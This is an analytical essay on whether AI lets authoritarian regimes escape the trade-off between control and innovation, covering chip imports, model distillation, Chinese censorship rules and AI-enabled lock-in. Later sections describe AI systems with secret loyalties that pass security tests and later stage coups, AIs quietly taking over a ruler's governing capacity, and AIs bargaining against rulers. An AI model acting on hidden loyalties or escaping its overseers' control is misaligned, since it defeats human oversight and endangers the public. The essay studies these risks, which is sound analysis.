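A regime can also leave the inventing to other countries. The Gulf monarchies have the money to do this on a large scale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 is building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. To win American trust, G42 had earlier sold its stakes in Chinese companies and begun removing Huawei's equipment.

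The United Arab Emirates imports scientists as well as chips. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most need a job or a sponsor to stay. A foreign researcher at Abu Dhabi's AI university can think independently about mathematics without becoming a political force, because the government can end her residence. This may be the closest a modern ruler has come to having independent innovators without the political danger they pose, but it suits a small, rich state much better than a country as large as China.

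Relying on American chips and models makes Abu Dhabi dependent on Washington. If the United States stopped new exports, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working but fall behind within a few years. Access to a closed American model could end in a day. OpenAI cut off users in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based.

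Open-weight models remove that risk. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama 2. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce this. The Russian bank T-Bank built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen, and an Abu Dhabi laboratory used Qwen to build K2 Think, a reasoning model it released in 2025.

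Regimes that build on Alibaba's models depend on its willingness to publish the next one. In 2025 Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models, but not the largest, Qwen3-Max. These regimes may also import Chinese censorship. Pan and Xu warn in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that foreign companies could spread it unintentionally by building applications on Chinese models. A Gulf ruler might not mind that DeepSeek avoids discussing Tiananmen Square, but he would want a model that avoids his own scandals, and he would need his own engineers to produce it.

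### Learning from a rival's model

Developers can also import capability through distillation, which means training a model on a foreign model's answers. American companies accused Chinese firms of this months before US agencies did. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. In some, Claude graded answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, so DeepSeek seems to have used an American model to help train its own to comply with Chinese censorship.

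Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger operation in which Chinese firms passed their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Stan (*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
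| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | not given |
| Xiaomi | just over 400,000 | not given |

Anthropic competes with these firms and has an interest in tighter American rules, and outsiders can't check its logs. But China's own regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took the accusation seriously. It summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named, including SenseTime and MiniMax, then investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot over Chinese users' data that may have reached Anthropic.

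The regulator's concern reflects a trade-off in this method. To collect Claude's answers to realistic questions, a company has to send it those questions, which can contain Chinese users' private information and business secrets. A government therefore can't use this method to get the best models and still keep full control of its citizens' data. By September, the regulator had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot but had not decided on any penalty, according to Stan.

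Each way of importing AI gives somebody outside the country a hold over the regime.

| Route | Who could stop it | What the regime would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a closed model | The developer or its government, in a day | Nothing |
| Buying chips | The exporting country | Chips that slowly become outdated |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Nobody, for a published version | The model, but no successor |
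| Training on a foreign model's answers | The developer, if it detects the accounts | The answers and the model it trained on them |

None of these routes alone takes a regime past the foreign frontier. But in the third and fourth, the regime keeps what it has gained, and its own engineers, such as the many at Alibaba and Moonshot, can build on it.

### The tests a Chinese model must pass

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could shape public opinion must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

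A technical standard of February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these principles. Developers must sample at least 4,000 items from their training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The permitted list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

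Regulators then test the models. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a Hangzhou company had failed the first time for reasons it did not understand, and had needed months of guessing and adjusting to pass. The Cyberspace Administration ran a further campaign between April and July 2025, and then reported that companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI for other purposes, so a weapons laboratory may use an uncensored model. Companies can also censor a chatbot without changing its model by using a separate program to check and erase its answers, as DeepSeek's app does.

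### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that Beijing had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the essential facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist the police arrested.

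| Model, asked in Chinese | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (OpenAI's models only) |

Some wrong answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Other answers disputed the question or left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model did not mention the Great Firewall and praised the government for creating "a clean space".

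Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data or weaker technology could explain the gap. Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, which they would not be if the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one in the study from before the Measures took effect. That is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that the regulations caused the censorship.

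DeepSeek is the most worrying case for a ruler. Although it was by far the most capable of the four Chinese models, it gave the most false answers. An official would notice if a model refused to answer, but he may believe a false answer. If he used the public version to learn about unrest, he might learn less than he would from an American chatbot. He could order a private version without the restrictions, but its users would know things that the rest of the government did not, and somebody would have to decide whom to trust with it.

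### Does censorship spread to other work?

In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political restrictions make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a question Pan and Xu did not address. It combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions, which mostly concerned who the code was for, and gave DeepSeek-R1 every combination five times. Without a sensitive description, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

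The refusals are hard to explain except by censorship. The rise in flaws is less certain, because CrowdStrike highlighted one of the largest increases among many combinations. Even if the true rate were 19% for every description, the highest observed rate would be about 25% by chance, with 250 programs for each. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to avoid certain subjects had given it negative associations with them, which then affected its code. It did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the flaws deliberately.

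An experiment in the opposite direction gives that explanation some support. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Training a model to lie about Liu Xiaobo might also change its behavior on other subjects, although nobody has run that experiment.

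Training a model to refuse requests can also weaken its reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests. A crude method, training the models to give short refusals, reduced their reasoning accuracy by about 30%, while a gentler method reduced it by about 7%. The study used small models and datasets, and AI companies have much better methods.

Other tests found almost no loss of ability. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models, some of them Chinese, and found that refusal depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing this pattern made the models stop refusing but hardly changed their other abilities. This suggests that a developer can add refusals without affecting much else, and that anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

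In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering 300 subjects that China censors. It reported that the new version answered questions on these subjects and scored about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had been suppressing an ability that the model still had, the scores should have risen. This comparison could not show whether censorship had kept the model from learning an ability in the first place.

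Removing a subject from the training data is a more thorough form of control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about biological weapons out of the data for a small model, which then did poorly on that subject but as well as an unfiltered model on others. Politics is a broader subject than biological weapons, so a censor who removed everything about famine, corruption and protest would also remove a good deal of economics, history and public health.

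On this evidence, censorship need not make a model noticeably worse at mathematics, chip design or most programming. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding although Moonshot must follow the same rules as other Chinese developers. The loss is greater in subjects close to politics, and censorship already harms Chinese social science. A regime could thus have AI that is good at engineering but poor at sociology, much as the Soviet Union had good physicists and bad geneticists. Unlike the Soviet Union, it could lift the restrictions for a few trusted users.

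### State media in everyone's training data

Censorship and propaganda also reach models built in democracies. Osmonbekov's *"Multi-part case study on China's media"* (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found more than three million documents resembling Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. American models completed distinctive phrases from such media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

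The researchers then asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions about half the time. It was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. State media may not explain the whole gap, because ordinary Chinese writers may also be kinder to their country than foreigners are. But across 37 countries, the models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

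The retraining experiment on Meta's Llama 2 supports the state media explanation. Training the model on 6,400 state-scripted news items tilted its answers towards Beijing. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 items they described it as democratic and used the party's own term, "people's democracy".

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, found that political restrictions carry over into AI models too. Its researchers, sending requests from Australia, asked ten models for material criticising governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none,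 so developers can avoid the problem.

Yang and Roberts (2023) describe in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* how authoritarian governments shape the text that democracies' models learn from, and how data from democracies help those governments build better tools of repression. Posts from Twitter, for example, improved Yang's censorship model.

For now, the flow of information across the border favours the regime, which can collect foreign text freely while keeping its citizens from reading it. Yang notes that China banned ChatGPT for fear of what it might let through the Great Firewall. But a model trained on foreign text can reproduce what the regime wants to hide, so engineers have to train it not to. If the regime removed that text from the training data, it would lose the examples that teach its software to recognise dissent.

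## Would a regime freed from the trade-off last indefinitely?

Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. China's leaders let people return to fairly normal lives soon after Mao died. In the Econlib blog post *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control private life and belief as well as politics, are bound to be short-lived or have only been unlucky. His answer rests largely on the trade-off between control and innovation.

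Caplan thought that how long such a regime lasted depended mainly on succession. The founder believes in the system but his heirs may not, and the surest way to raise heirs who do is to shut out foreign ideas. A regime with freer rivals can't do that without falling dangerously far behind them. It has to let some of its future leaders learn from abroad, and some come home with doubts. Alexander Yakovlev, for instance, spent a year at Columbia University as a Soviet exchange student in the late 1950s. Three decades later he was the chief architect of glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of letting people criticise the party openly.

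A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Nobody outside could overthrow it, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, as a writer on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and then lasting a thousand more. His guess depended heavily on whether rival countries survived, falling to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease and rising to 25% if only one remained.

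Advanced AI could affect both halves of the dilemma. If it did the research that independent people used to do, a regime could keep up with its rivals without sending anyone to study at foreign universities such as Columbia. It might also solve the succession problem.

### Storing a ruler's goals

A ruler's plans usually decay after his death. His heirs want other things, officials reinterpret his instructions, and he is no longer there to correct them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in roughly these steps:

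1. The ruler decides on a set of rules, which can be very complicated. Engineers train an AGI to understand them and to have their enforcement as its goal.
2. The AGI runs the country, or every police and military AI obeys the rules and consults the AGI when their meaning is unclear.
3. The regime keeps copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. AIs that go on learning may drift away from their original goals. The regime therefore reloads the original AGI from time to time and has it check them.
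5. The police AIs watch for anyone who tries to build armed AIs that don't obey the rules.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Keeping the files safe is the easy part. Suppose a regime has five copies, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies from the survivors at the start of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. Events that hit every copy at once, such as a war or a sabotaged update, are a bigger danger. If such an event happened every 10,000 years on average, extra copies would hardly help.

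Training the AGI is much harder. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, and the first step depends on someone learning how.

The fourth step has a separate problem, which is that an AGI frozen in 2040 would know nothing of the weapons, industries and political movements of 2140 and would need a briefing before it could judge anything. Whoever wrote the briefing would influence the ruling, much as Wuhan's officials kept the reported number of pneumonia cases low by choosing what counted as a case. The regime could have other copies of the original AGI write the briefings, but those copies would also depend on outside sources for their facts.

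A dictator might prefer to have no successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could continue indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But Stalin wanted power for himself, and if each copy wanted power for itself, they would be rivals. An AGI whose goal is to enforce a written constitution avoids this problem, since all its copies share that goal.

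MacAskill also suggests that a dictatorship may eventually have no need to watch its citizens. He expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments could one day choose children's preferences too. A ruler who had designed all his subjects to approve of him would not need informers or opinion polls. This possibility is much more speculative than the rest of the argument, and it would come too late to help a regime through its first decades.

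### Ten years, then twenty

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has built an AGI that can enforce a constitution.

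The argument depends on how fast a regime's risk of losing power falls. The invented figures below compare an ordinary regime with two that follow MacAskill's pattern of ten years, then twenty, then forty.

| Chance of losing power | Still in power after 150 years | After 1,270 years | After 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 21% | 1 in 650,000 | practically none |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 66% | 48% | 17% |
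| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each new one | 82% | 81% | 81% |

The regime in the second row is far more durable than an ordinary one, but it still eventually falls. The regime in the third row has about a four-in-five chance of lasting forever, because its later risks are so small that they add up to little, even over unlimited time.

MacAskill argues that the risk would fall because leaders with superintelligent advisers would make fewer mistakes, and better technology would protect them from the kinds of floods and epidemics that have brought down earlier governments. He doesn't estimate how fast it would fall, and the history of long-lived regimes gives little reason to expect one to last forever. China's Communist Party has studied its own survival and the Soviet collapse for decades, yet it did not foresee the 2022 protests in which people in several cities held up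 blank sheets of paper.

### When there is nothing left to invent

New technology has often destabilized regimes, and the tsars Acemoglu and Robinson describe tried to block it for that reason. MacAskill thinks this source of upheaval could end at "technological maturity", a hypothetical point when a society has discovered nearly everything it could discover. The trade-off between control and innovation would then no longer matter, because a regime would lose nothing by being bad at inventing.

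If the number of useful ideas is finite, a tightly controlled country would eventually almost catch up with a free one, but its regime would have to survive until then. Suppose there are 1,000 useful ideas in all, and that each year the free country finds 5% of those it still lacks while the controlled one finds 3%. After 25 years the free country has 723 ideas and the controlled one has 533. After a century they have 994 and 952, and after two centuries the free country is only about two ideas ahead. The gap is widest in the early decades, which is when the free country would be best able to use its lead against the controlled one.

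Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, accept that ideas might run out but point to an argument that they never will. Finding a field's basic laws may begin invention there rather than end it. Mathematicians worked out what computers can and cannot compute before anyone built a modern one, and people have been inventing new uses for computers ever since. If ideas keep coming but get steadily harder to find, as economists usually assume, the controlled country never catches up.

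### Must one power already dominate?

Goldstein and Salib's main objection is that Finnveden and colleagues assume the hardest part, a single "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No government in history has had that. The important question is then how such an institution could arise, which is more a matter of politics than of technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create one. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in democracies would agree, because elections and divided powers give the losing side another chance, and a dominant institution would permanently remove it. Groups that want a binding deal can already use contracts, laws and treaties of varying strength, and might not want one that lasts forever.

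This is a good reply to the idea of a negotiated world government, but it is less convincing if one country gets far ahead in AI. MacAskill expects that once AI rapidly improves itself, even a small lead could become a decisive advantage, and he thinks a single dominant country or alliance is fairly likely in the decades after AGI. The evidence from AI research is too uncertain to rule this out or to rely on it. Goldstein and Salib also say only that they see no obvious path to a dominant institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, whose elections and separated powers would not stop a dictatorship that developed AGI first.

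A regime could also lock itself in at home without dominating the world. MacAskill points out that one country could follow the same steps within its own borders, and keep its share of power if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Two countries could even have AIs enforce a treaty not to compete in new weapons. Neither would then have to worry about falling behind, so Caplan's check would disappear even though both countries remained.

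Goldstein and Salib also doubt that revolution will become impossible. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that technology may put very destructive weapons within reach of ordinary people. Fearing this, rulers might share more wealth to keep people content, or they might use the danger to justify watching everyone. Citizens can also use AI peacefully. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that it helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. In Truex's interview, Molly Roberts recalls that people said the same about social media, which ended up helping both protesters and police.

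### People who can refuse

Lian objects that a regime still needs people to act on what its surveillance finds. In December 1989, Romanian soldiers fired on protesters but changed sides within days, and Ceauşescu fell. But refusal often fails to stop a crackdown. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian of the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The party sent him to prison and found other commanders who would. In January 2026, Iran's security forces obeyed their orders.

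Refusal to obey orders threatens a ruler when it spreads, and it spreads much as protest does. A soldier who thinks he is the only one with doubts will probably obey, but he may not if he knows that half his unit shares them.

Gunitsky (2026), who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that AI gives autocrats two possible answers to unreliable subordinates. The first is to watch them more closely. An AI could notice changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informers who have interests of their own. It could also notice changes in soldiers' messages, so that commanders could separate the doubters before they found one another. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa similarly expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to root out civil servants who work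 slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate, and who have quietly protected democracy by doing so. But the people being watched can sometimes turn the system off, as Chinese counties did with the anti-corruption system Zero Trust.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could also eventually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and so have most governments. With enough automation, a handful of people could seize power and then hold it, even in an established democracy. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article from Georgetown University, likewise predicts that AI will automate violence as well as surveillance.

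Lian's objection is much weaker against a regime with such an army, but it is unclear how soon one could exist. Drones already do much of the killing in Ukraine, though people still fly most of them. Controlling a city is also a different job from attacking one, because police have to search flats, guard prisoners and tell protesters from passers-by. Machines need repairs, fuel and ammunition, and the people who supply these could also refuse. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers now, and they would not have to see the people they were harming.

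Lian is right for now, and the protection he describes could last a long time, but it would weaken gradually. Even partial automation would help a ruler, because one who needs 100,000 loyal men is safer than one who needs a million.

### An AI that serves somebody else

Harari worries that the ruler's own AI systems would come to control him. In the Spotmedia interview, he points out that an AI that manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies, obstacles that a dictatorship lacks. Elsewhere he says that the only thing missing for an algorithm to take over is enough trust in it among the people at the top.

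An AI could gain this kind of power without plotting to. Niu (2026) describes "chancellorization", in which a ruler keeps formal authority while the real capacity to govern moves to the AI that prepares his decisions. The ruler can't check the AI's work, and its failures become harder for anyone to see even if they are no less common. Niu draws on imperial China, where emperors long faced this problem. In 1380 the first Ming emperor executed his chancellor for plotting and abolished the post. He then had to handle officials' reports himself, once more than 1,600 in little over a week. His successors relied on secretaries and eunuchs, and by the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian was governing in the name of an emperor who took little interest in government.

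Emperors could still get rid of such men. Wei Zhongxian fell within months after a new emperor took the throne, because the guards obeyed the emperor rather than him. If an AI also commanded the police and the army, a ruler who had become its puppet would have no force to use against it. Automating enforcement therefore weakens Lian's objection and strengthens Harari's.

Goldstein and Salib think the lock-in argument overlooks bargaining between rulers and AIs. AIs with goals of their own would come into conflict with the leaders they served, and poor AIs might want a share of the wealth, just as poor citizens do. A ruler would then have to make concessions to his AIs, as earlier rulers did to workers. How much the AIs could demand depends on whether he could replace them. Unlike a striking scientist, an AI can be reset to an earlier version, provided the ruler has engineers or other AIs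 that he trusts to do it. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an AI with the right goals has nothing to bargain for. If so, the dispute depends on whether engineers can make AIs with exactly the goals a ruler wants, which argument alone can't settle.

An AI that turns on a dictator is at least as likely to be serving another person as acting for itself. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty to himself, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup for him. A dictator who replaces his soldiers with robots therefore still faces the loyalty-competence trade-off, but with the robots' developers instead of his generals. He could buy from several competing developers and have each inspect the others' models, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend to democracies. The developers could then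 report each other's treachery, but he would have to tolerate several powerful groups of engineers, which rulers who fear independent people try to avoid.

The dictator's fall would not necessarily help the citizens. Gunitsky retells a 1964 story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king has his court and family killed, then uses machinery to extend himself through his whole capital. Nobody is left to betray him, but he is finally threatened by his own dreams. In reality, somebody else would take over the machinery. If an engineer or an AI replaced the dictator, the new ruler would inherit the cameras and robots, and the regime might survive.

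### Surviving, keeping pace and dominating

Regimes can survive at home, keep up with freer rivals or dominate them, and these need different things from AI.

| Aim | Research without independent people | AI that outsiders and untrusted engineers don't control | True information | Control that doesn't spoil the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive at home | Not needed | Needed if AI does the enforcing | Useful, but a very repressive ruler can do without much of it | The AI must stay loyal, but can be poor at science |
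| Keep pace with freer rivals | Needed in full | Needed at the frontier | Needed about the economy | Needed in science and industry |
| Dominate rivals | Needed, along with a lead | Needed | Needed, also about rivals' strength | Needed |

North Korea shows that a regime can survive with little innovation. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, although by South Korean estimates income per head is about a thirtieth of the South's. The regime has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that doesn't want it to collapse. A similar regime today could run its surveillance on a downloaded open-weight model that nobody could switch off. If it also handed enforcement to AI, it would need engineers it could trust and AI that would obey each new ruler.

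Such a regime might last for generations, but lasting indefinitely would be harder. Its rivals would go on inventing, and one of them might find a way to disable its nuclear weapons. Unless defence had become permanently easier than attack, the regime would then survive only as long as its rivals chose to leave it alone, and Caplan's check would still be working, though slowly.

A regime can keep pace with free countries only if AI does all the essential research, because free countries can use the same AI and also have independent people. The regime would also have to obtain frontier models without relying on foreign suppliers and learn the truth about its own industries. Markets could provide some of that information, as Hayek argued. The regime could still know fairly little about what its citizens thought.

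A regime would need more than the end of the trade-off to dominate its rivals. If all four conditions held, it would invent only as well as a free country of the same size and wealth. It would need another advantage, such as more people, more electricity or an earlier start. It would also need accurate information about other countries, since Putin's invasion of Ukraine shows how a badly informed ruler can misuse a strong army. 80,000 Hours' careers-advice page *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls it a tall order for a regime to dominate a large part of the world and also eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change.

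A regime would need much less innovation once it had no rivals left. It could then let research stagnate, as Caplan feared, and forbid new technology that threatened it.

The same page mentions another route to dominance, which is taking control of an existing great power. A small group that used AI to seize power in the leading AI country would take over models, chips and laboratories that free people had built. It could start with a lead that a dictatorship would otherwise have to build itself, and if it moved quickly against other countries, the damage it did to research at home might come too late to matter. Caplan's argument that control makes a country fall behind is therefore much less reassuring about a free country that stops being free while it is ahead than about regimes that start behind.
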